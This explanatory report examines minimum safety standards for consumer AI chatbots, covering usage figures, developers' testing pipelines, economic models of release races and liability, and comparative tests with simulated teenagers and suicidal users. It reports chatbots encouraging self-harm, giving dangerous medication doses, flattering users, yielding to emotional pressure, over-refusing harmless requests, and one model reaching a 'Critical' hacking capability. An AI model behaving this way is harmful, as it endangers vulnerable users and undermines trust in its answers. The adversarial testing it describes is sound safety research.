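# Minimum safety standards for consumer AI chatbots, and the effect of release pace on safety testing

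## What a minimum safety standard for chatbots would be

A minimum safety standard for AI chatbots is a requirement that every chatbot offered to the public would have to meet. Governments have long set such requirements for cars, medicines and toys. Chatbot companies still decide most of their safety work for themselves, including which dangerous conversations to test and how much time to leave for testing before a release. Critics usually argue that chatbots respond so differently in the same dangerous conversation that all of them should have to meet a common minimum, and that companies now release new versions too quickly to test them properly.

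A chatbot is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) help with homework, code, letters and many other tasks. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for Virginia's legislature, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that this distinction is not useful for policy, because people also turn to general-purpose chatbots for company. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey in which teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT.

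### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of separate people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted logins and browser cookies, so someone who had two accounts, or who cleared their cookies and came back, could be counted twice. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that Gemini reached 1 billion monthly users in August. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use both apps.

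Surveys give firmer figures for the United States, where 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). In Pew's autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 64% had used a chatbot and more than one in four did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. In October, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarised a newer survey of 1,211 young people, in which 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% used it at least weekly. The last two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 64% and 77% does not reliably measure growth.

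The share of young people who turn to chatbots for comfort is less certain. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers said they had used one for emotional support or advice. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) described most children as using chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

Many users are also younger than the companies' own rules allow. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 36% of nine-year-olds used chatbots. Olunrewaju notes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that many services rely mainly on the age users enter at sign-up. If a standard protects minors through special settings, those settings only help children whose age the company knows or guesses correctly.

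### From trained model to consumer product

Safety work happens at several points between the raw model and the app on a phone. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its new model that September, covers most of them.

The developer first gathers and filters the training text. OpenAI does this partly to reduce the amount of personal information in it. After the model has learned to predict text, a stage called post-training shapes how it behaves. At this stage OpenAI applies its content policies and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the training process strengthens the ones that score well. For Astra, OpenAI also built its rules for under-18s into post-training, so that the model itself should decline romantic role-play with a user known or predicted to be a minor.

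OpenAI then tests the model on difficult conversations modelled on real ones from its users and measures how often the answers stay within its policies. It also measures over-refusal, or how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model can look very safe by refusing too much. In the tests on self-harm and violence, the model typically has to recognise the danger from the conversation as a whole, because no single message reveals it. OpenAI deliberately chooses hard cases, so the scores do not measure how often bad answers occur in everyday use.

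The developer then builds the model into a product. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each conversation on how to behave in that app. Separate programs called classifiers scan messages and can block some of the harmful content that still gets through. ChatGPT also has limits on sensitive content for teenagers, break reminders, and parental controls. After launch, OpenAI keeps monitoring the categories it tested and adjusts these protections.

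One model can therefore become products with quite different protections. Anthropic released a single model under two names, and the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable has added classifiers that Mythos lacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had got worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt of its own chatbot, claude.ai, and left retraining for future releases. This is a reasonable fix for claude.ai users, but a company that builds its own chatbot on the model writes its own system prompt and does not automatically get the fix.

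A minimum standard would have to specify whether it applies to the model or to the product. OpenAI ran its main conversation tests on the model without the product's extra safeguards, but ran its under-18 tests with the teen protections switched on. The standard would also have to specify when a company must test again, since a chatbot can change considerably between launches.

### Harm to users and catastrophic misuse

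Chatbot safety covers two very different dangers. The first is harm to the person in the conversation. JCOTS lists delusional spirals, in which a user comes to believe things the chatbot made up, along with emotional dependence, sexual content that the user did not agree to, and encouragement to self-harm. Bad medical advice is another example. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) cites an investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave dangerous medication doses to researchers posing as teenagers. One study in the JCOTS review examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users spoke of suicidal thoughts, the chatbots tried to discourage self-harm in 56.4% of the exchanges and assisted or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers chose people who had already been harmed, so these are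 not rates for ordinary users.

The other danger is catastrophic misuse, in which a user harms other people, for example through large-scale hacking or by getting help with biological weapons. Developers test how much a model could help a determined attacker. OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, and Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI says this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would at first open the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers.

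The two kinds of test can also be scored differently. A test for harm to users typically reports the share of conversations that went well. In one of its tests against deliberate attackers, OpenAI allows the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. A small average failure rate is poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If a model fails 1% of the time and attempts are independent, its chance of resisting 100 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

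Good results on tests of how a chatbot treats users are little guide to whether it has dangerous capabilities, and vice versa. Astra crossed the Critical threshold for hacking while also beating its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's under-18 tests. Anthropic also separates the subjects, and has put hacking capability in one chapter of a system card and child safety, self-harm and disordered eating in another. Some of the conversational tests are quite new. OpenAI created its test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The chatbot laws that US states have passed recently deal overwhelmingly with emotional and relational harm to users, and a law of that sort would not have applied to the decision about Astra's hacking abilities.

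### Process, performance and design

A standard can regulate what a company does, what its product achieves, or how the product is built.

A process standard requires companies to take a step but doesn't set the result they must achieve. For example, a law might require every chatbot company to test how its product responds to suicidal users before each release and to publish the scores. A company with terrible scores would comply as long as it published them. This may still be the sensible place to start when nobody agrees on what a good score is. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and of incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and process standards would begin to fill that gap.

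A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. A regulator could base one on a test such as *VERA-MH* (2026), which assesses chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Using scoring rules that clinicians developed, a language model reads each conversation and judges whether the chatbot noticed the possible risk, confirmed it, guided the person towards human care, stayed supportive, and kept to the proper limits of an AI. A regulator could turn this test into a standard by setting a pass mark. The standard's value would then depend on the quality of the test. According to *VERA-MH*, the scoring rules will probably keep changing as expert opinion develops. Companies could also train their models to do well on a known test without doing equally well with real users.

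A design standard requires or forbids a feature. For example, it could ban chatbots from expressing distress when a user tries to leave, with lines such as "I'll miss you". An inspector can check for some features by opening the app. JCOTS recommends that legislation target design features instead of content. But many features both help and harm users. Follow-up questions can teach people to use a chatbot well, and they can also draw someone into the very long conversations in which delusions grow. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of telling the truth, is even harder to regulate with a design standard. It results from training and varies by degree, so a rule against it would need a measured limit, which would effectively make it a performance standard.

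### Who could set the minimum

Legislatures are currently the most active. US states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed one by the end of July, before California's Adam's Law. Regulators can also act without a new statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission and the states can already use their powers against unfair or deceptive practices when a company misrepresents how safe its chatbot is. EPIC also points to existing federal rules on children's data.

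Standards bodies write technical documents that are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. The IEEE, the engineers' organisation known for Wi-Fi standards, published a recommended practice in 2026 on AI systems that imitate empathy. An industry group could agree on a minimum standard for its members faster than a legislature could, but the companies with the worst products would have the least reason to join. JCOTS judges that voluntary commitments largely failed to prevent harm from social media.

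Courts, by contrast, act after someone has been hurt. EPIC and two consumer groups have drafted a model bill that treats a chatbot as a product and sets out when its maker is liable. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and other companies gradually learn the minimum from a series of such rulings. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took all reasonable care, which gives it a reason to prevent harm but no guidance on which tests to run.

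### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for a common minimum standard often conflate three claims: that developers differ in how much effort they put into safety, that competition shortens testing, and that a shared standard would help. Each could be true while the others are false.

Whether a legal minimum would help is a separate question from whether developers differ in safety or competition shortens testing. If every company tested for six weeks without pressure from rivals, but one allowed sexual role-play with teenagers, a minimum might still be useless if legislators set it so low that this company already met it. If competition cut testing from six weeks to two at every company, they might all be equally careless, and a comparison of their products would find no difference. A law restoring the lost four weeks might achieve little if testers had found the serious faults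 in the first few days. A minimum could do a lot of good even with a single company and no rivals, if that company neglected self-harm testing because its users bore the cost of the injuries.

Researchers can look for differences between developers by testing many products with the same conversations, or by comparing what companies publish, as the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index does. Direct comparison is difficult. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that no reproducible method existed for measuring deployed companion products under identical conditions. Differences in behaviour are also imperfect evidence of differences in effort, since a company can work hard on safety and still get poor results.

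Showing that competition cuts safety testing short requires records of when testers received a near-final version, when the company released it, and what rivals were doing at the time. A short testing window is weak evidence by itself, because automated tests can now do in hours what once took a team weeks. The evidence must also show that the company cut testing because a competitor was about to launch, and usually only staff or internal documents can establish that.

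Whether a minimum standard would help is the hardest of these questions to test. Researchers would need to compare harm with and without a rule, for instance before and after a law takes effect, and weigh any reduction in harm against drawbacks such as over-refusal. Chatbots change so often that findings from different years may not be comparable. JCOTS also concedes that there is little evidence yet of design features causing harm across whole populations. It still recommended legislation because some known harms are extreme and, in its judgement, companies have not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily. It also recommended that legislators review the effects of any law they pass, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

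## Economic theory: when competition cuts safety and when a minimum helps

Economists have argued since the 1970s about when a government should forbid the sale of low-quality products. Their models mostly concern ordinary goods and professions such as medicine, but much of the reasoning also applies to chatbots. Companies may supply too little safety because customers can't see it, because a rival might release first, or because other people bear the harm. The case for a minimum standard depends on which of these causes is present, and in some models a minimum does more harm than good.

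### When customers cannot judge quality

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Leland studied markets in which sellers know how good their products are but buyers do not. As the blog Healthcare Economist explains the model, buyers will pay only what the average product is worth to them, so good and bad sellers all receive the same price. That price doesn't cover the costs of the best sellers, whose products cost more to supply, so they leave. Average quality then drops, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave, until the best remaining seller just breaks even.

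An example with invented numbers shows how a minimum standard can help or harm a market. Suppose 100 sellers have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller's cost equals its quality. Buyers value a product at 20 plus 1.2 times its quality, but they can't see the quality of each product, so they pay according to the average. With no rule, only sellers up to quality 50 stay, because the average quality is then 25, buyers pay 20 + 1.2 × 25 = 50, and sellers with higher costs would lose money. If the government bans products below quality 20, the price rises to 80 and sellers between 50 and 80 return to the market. The total gain from trade, which is the products' value to buyers minus their cost, rises from 1,250 to 1,800. If the government instead bans products below 80, only 20 sellers remain and the gain falls to 760.

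According to Healthcare Economist, a low enough minimum always helps in the general version of the model. Minimums help most when buyers care a lot about quality, would keep buying at a higher price, and quality is cheap to supply. In the abstract of the original paper, Leland claims only that minimums raise welfare "in a number of cases". Certification would probably work better where it is practical, since buyers could identify good products without the rest being banned. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that the case for a minimum can fail if suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising, and concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify one.

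The assumption about buyers fits chatbot safety well. A parent can find out in a few minutes whether a chatbot explains fractions clearly, but not how it would respond to their child in a crisis. The assumption that each seller's quality is fixed fits less well, because a chatbot company chooses how much safety work to do and can change that with each release.

Shapiro modelled sellers who can cut quality and make a quick profit before buyers notice. Reputation discourages this without regulation, because trusted sellers charge more than their costs and would lose that premium if they let quality fall. But Kranton (2003) showed in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that competition for customers can drive prices down until the premium disappears. A free chatbot has no price premium to lose, although the company behind it may still lose subscribers and business clients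 after a scandal.

### How competing firms respond to a standard

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that choose their quality and then compete on price, in a market where buyers can compare products. In the model, higher quality raises a firm's fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers it has. Much chatbot safety work is also a fixed cost, since a test for dangerous medical advice costs about the same whether the product has a thousand users or a million.

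Without a minimum standard, firms offer different levels of quality partly to avoid a price war. A minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which narrows the gap between them. The better firm already meets the standard but improves too, to stay ahead. It can't fully restore the gap, so the firms compete harder on price. All customers are better off, and more people buy. The case for a minimum is stronger for safety products, where one person's purchase also protects others.

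This result depends on how the firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed costs but had firms compete over how much to supply instead of over price, and found that even a mild minimum lowered total welfare. Pezzino found that with three domestic firms competing in this way, a minimum raised average quality but still lowered welfare, though the entry of foreign firms might reverse the loss.

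Chatbot subscriptions look more like Ronnen's market, because companies set a price and serve whoever signs up, though a shortage of computing power would make the amount they can supply matter more. But in Ronnen's model, the better firm improves because customers notice the difference and pay for it. If customers can't see how safe a chatbot is, a minimum standard may make the worst products safer without improving the best ones. Requiring companies to publish comparable test results would help customers see the difference.

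### Races to release first

The models so far leave out time. In a race, a company that spends longer on safety risks arriving second.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum possible capability is *μ*. When *μ* is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

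The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows how capable anyone is, each of the *n* teams chooses

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. More generally, teams stop reducing safety when they gain too little from it.

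More information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when both know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal.

Chatbot companies release new versions repeatedly, and the runner-up keeps its customers, so the market differs from a race with a single finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies may still rush to stay ahead, provided that being first is valuable. They acknowledge that it may not be, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

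They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them. Whether a hurry to release leads to unsafe products therefore also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. In medicine, official review deadlines put time pressure on the regulator as well.

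### An illustrative example with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each chooses short or long testing before a release. Each firm's cost is the cost of testing plus the losses it expects from harm, such as lawsuits and departing customers. The total is 17 with short testing and 13 with long testing, because the longer testing reduces expected losses by more than it adds to testing costs. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one chooses short testing, it releases first and wins 70 of the 100.

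| One firm's profit | Rival tests long | Rival tests short |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests long | 37 | 17 |
| Firm tests short | 53 | 33 |

If the rival tests long, a firm earns 53 by testing short and 37 by testing long. If the rival tests short, it earns 33 by testing short and 17 by testing long. Each firm earns more by testing short whatever its rival does, so both test short and earn 33. Both would earn 37 if they both tested long, so they should welcome a rule that made them do so.

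The result depends on how much extra market share, *g*, a firm gains by releasing first. In the table, *g* is 20, the difference between 70 and an even split of 50. Against a rival that tests long, a firm earns 50 + *g* − 17, or 33 + *g*, by testing short and 37 by testing long. Against a rival that tests short, it earns 33 by testing short and 50 − *g* − 13, or 37 − *g*, by testing long. In both cases, short testing is more profitable only if *g* is more than 4, the amount long testing saves the firm. If *g* is less than 4, both firms test long without a rule. Anyone who argues for a rule because of competition should therefore be able to show that a few weeks' head start wins a meaningful number of customers.

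Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other firm will cooperate, larger gains if both do, smaller losses for a firm that cooperates alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cooperative rival, and larger losses if nobody cooperates. In this example, trust alone would not change a firm's choice, because short testing earns 16 more whatever the rival does. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of more than 16 for short testing would be enough.

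Repetition can also help. Suppose each firm tests long until the other tests short, and then tests short forever. A firm that breaks this arrangement earns 53 once and 33 in every later round, instead of 37 each time. That leaves it worse off if it values the next round at more than 80% of the current one. Most chatbot companies probably do, because their releases come so close together. But a firm can only respond to short testing it knows about, and companies can see when their rivals released a chatbot much more easily than how long they tested it.

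### Harm that no company pays for

In the example so far, the firms pay for all the relevant harm. In practice, a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot or follows its bad advice may never complain, let alone sue.

Suppose a further round of testing would cost each firm 3 and spare its users harm worth 8, none of which the firm would have had to pay for. Neither firm would run the tests, even if releasing first brought no advantage, and a firm with no rivals wouldn't run them either. A rule requiring the tests would produce a net gain of 5 for each firm and its users combined.

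A rule makes all firms stuck in a race better off, so at least some of them should ask for one. But if the problem is harm to users that firms don't pay for, a rule makes every firm worse off and gives each a reason to oppose it. Industry support for a minimum may therefore mean that it deals with the race but does not address the harm to users. That harm is also hard to measure because it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

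### Models from 2026

More recent work shows that competition can raise or lower safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. One provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms, which build products on it, and both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. Accidents cost the firms money, so a firm with a safer product has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

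The provider may invest too little in safety because its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. A minimum safety standard for the underlying model could help, and so could a subsidy. In this economic model, competition can also cut the firms' profits so much that total safety investment falls.

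Firms in Tsoy's model bear the cost of accidents and, unlike those in the two-firm example, lose no time by investing in safety. The model is therefore good evidence that competition can improve safety when accidents are expensive for the company, but it doesn't cover cases where testing delays a release or where users bear the harm.

Other new models consider catastrophes that would hurt every firm. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms decide how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their AI gets too far ahead of the safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without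 a rule requiring it.

Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a lead before the other reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a level of safety once, while these firms can keep watching and responding to each other.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between three labs. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, this would take 69 months. Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence of whether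 real labs race, but it does show how much the effects of different rules would vary if they did.

When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a common rule. Safety requirements that don't limit speed also achieve less. In the model, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule. Gan applies this to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the audits can lower risk but don't slow the labs down.

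These catastrophe models give less reason to expect companies to restrain themselves when the harm falls on individual users. Every company has a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin everyone, but when one company's chatbot harms a teenager, its rivals lose nothing and may even gain customers.

### Objections to a minimum

Safety testing is mostly a fixed cost, so a minimum standard burdens small companies more. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a chatbot with a billion users would spend half a cent per user, and one with 100,000 users would spend $50. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Leland offers some support for this, finding that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high.

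A regulator could reduce the burden on small companies by providing free tests or asking for less paperwork. Exempting them would be risky, because a small companion app can harm a user as badly as ChatGPT can. Losing some competitors wouldn't necessarily make chatbots less safe, since more competitors mean more danger in most versions of the race models. A rule that drove out small companies might reduce the pressure to rush, but it might also raise prices and leave users with less choice.

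The minimum may also be set at the wrong level. If it is below what companies already do, nothing changes, as Tsoy shows. If it is too strict, firms may stop using the model, or its provider may leave the market. Tsoy also discusses earlier work by Laufer and colleagues (2025), in which a weak standard reduced investment in safety. Tsoy's model, which includes competition between the firms that use the AI, does not reproduce this result, so whether a weak standard reduces investment seems to depend on how the market works. Even a well-chosen minimum generally removes products that some people would like to buy, as Shapiro found.

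Regulators often lack the information to set a minimum standard at the right level. Askell and colleagues point out that even AI developers struggle to measure how safe their systems are. A strict performance standard based on a poor test could easily lead companies to make their chatbots refuse any conversation about suicide, including conversations that help people. Until the tests improve, a process standard is the safer choice.

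Some companies might do only what the minimum requires. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what firms already choose doesn't make them cut back, because they still save money by avoiding accidents. The risk is greater if customers assume that every legal chatbot is equally safe, because a careful company then gets no credit for its extra testing and earns no return on it.

Finally, a minimum standard may not reach some developers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move fairly easily, so countries might compete to attract them with lax rules. A rule about consumer products is harder to avoid, because a government can apply it to any chatbot offered in its territory, wherever the developer is based. But the government can do much less about a free model that people download and run on their own computers.

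If the rule in the two-firm example requires only one firm to do long testing, that firm's profit falls from 33 to 17 and its rival's rises to 53. Users are still safer than with no rule, because the share of the market using a product with short testing falls from 100% to 70%. But the firm that complies bears the whole cost, which gives it a strong reason to move away or lobby for repeal.

### Liability as an alternative

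The law could make companies pay for harm after it happens instead of setting a minimum in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over regulation because a company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. If the company must pay for harm, it can choose precautions that suit the product. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the best uniform standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies have to do too much and riskier ones are allowed to do too little. For chatbots,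 this might mean requiring the same tests for a homework helper and a romantic companion.

The other problem is that companies often don't pay for all the harm they cause. In the model, a company chooses the amount of care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *q* is the chance that a victim sues. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *h*, and the company's assets, *y*, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm, one victim in five sues, and the company has $4 million. The company then treats the accident as costing 0.2 × $4 million, or $800,000, which is less than a tenth of the real harm, so it will take too little care.

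Both weaknesses matter for chatbots. OpenAI could pay damages that would bankrupt the maker of a small companion app. Lawsuits are also difficult when the harm has several possible causes, as a suicide usually does, or when it is spread thinly over many people, as emotional dependence may be. Shavell gives health risks as an example of harm that is hard to trace to its source. Strict liability, as in a bill proposed in New Jersey, would spare victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to show what caused the harm. It also wouldn't help if the company had no money. Negligence law can work better than strict liability on a company with few assets, because the company owes nothing if it takes proper care.

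Liability can also stop a race. In the two-firm example, if lawsuits added more than 16 to the cost of short testing and nothing to the cost of long testing, both firms would choose long testing. But this works only if the firms expect those lawsuits when they choose how long to test, and a court may take years to rule on a product, by which time its maker may have replaced it several times.

Shavell concludes that combining liability and regulation is usually best. If companies always paid in full for the harm they caused, liability would be enough. If they almost never paid, regulation alone would do just as well as the combination. Between these extremes, a minimum standard raises the level of care at companies that would otherwise take very little, and liability gives riskier companies a reason to do more than the minimum. With liability in place, the minimum can be lower, which also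 makes it cheaper for small and low-risk companies to meet. Shavell includes activities with serious health risks among those the law should constrain directly.

This combination works only if a company that meets the minimum can still be liable for harm. If the law treated compliance as a complete defence, a company with an especially risky chatbot would have no legal reason to do more than the minimum.

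## Tests that put the same conversations to different chatbots

Economic models can explain why some companies might provide less safety than others, but only tests can show whether their chatbots behave differently. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that developers reported fairly standardised tests of what models can do, but not of how safe they are. Several research groups have since compared chatbots using similar methods. They describe a person, such as a 15-year-old who hints at self-harm, and a language model plays that person in a conversation with each chatbot. Another language model, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria. The simulated person reacts to what the chatbot says, so the wording varies, but every chatbot faces the same situation. These tests score individual products, unlike Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in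 which experts grade whole companies.

### Simulated teenagers

The largest of these studies is *SAFE-Teen*, which researchers at Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI published in November 2026. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. At important moments, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, when a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. This gave 983 versions of the scenarios, which the researchers ran on 18 chatbot configurations (17 models, one of them at two settings) to collect 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each.

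Fourteen of the 22 scoring criteria concern acute dangers such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders, six concern medical advice and therapy, and two concern emotional dependence and romantic or sexual relationships. The judge gives a pass, a partial pass or a fail on each criterion that applies, and the study counts the worst rating across all versions of a scenario. A failure rate of 40% therefore means that the chatbot failed 40% of the applicable criteria at least once, not that 40% of its conversations went badly.

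The researchers ran the scenarios once with no added instructions and once with a "teen-aware" system prompt. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. The table gives the rates, calculated from the study's counts, for eight of the configurations.

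| Model | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (extra-high reasoning) | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 32.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.0% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% |

The short prompt helped every chatbot, but much more with some problems than others. It could evidently stop a chatbot from playing a girlfriend, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of those failures became only partial passes. When a teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without the prompt. In cases of recent self-harm, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent close to 75% of the time.

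Chatbots also did worse when the teenager pushed back. Without the prompt, emotional pressure after a refusal raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly told a 16-year-old with nightmares that it couldn't say whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. After several more pleas, it said the disorder was likely, a failure that a single-question test would have missed.

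The researchers also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots record before they reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when this reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't include a plan for every necessary step, and 14% when the plan was complete. Some of that difference may arise because obvious risks are also easier to handle. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused it.

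### Users in a suicidal crisis

The Singapore government's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI tested consumer products directly in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, used six simulated people, including a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each appeared at two stages, first thinking about suicide and then planning it. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each person and stage on each of eight products or characters, 960 in total.

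The judge looked for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that a situation is hopeless, discouraging professional care or describing a method. A conversation counts as sustained harm if it contains at least five instances of these behaviours.

| Product | Conversations with sustained harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
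| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 (12 conversations against 20, out of 120) could easily be chance, but the difference between either of them and the companion apps is too large to be chance. The character with the worst result was also the one a distressed person might most reasonably choose. Even the two best chatbots showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations, but they rarely continued it.

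Recognising a crisis didn't ensure a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still caused sustained harm in 82.5%. When the simulated person moved from suicidal thoughts to an explicit plan, GPT-5.5's rate of sustained harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6 to 18. Part of the increase may come from the judge, because explicit plans make harmful replies easier to spot.

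These results are strong evidence that the products differ, but the researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the differences come from training, system prompts or some other part of the design.

### Whether newer versions are safer

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a more adversarial test on nine older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on every model, or 810 conversations in total. A model played the user, with instructions to provoke a failure, and stopped when it succeeded or after ten turns.

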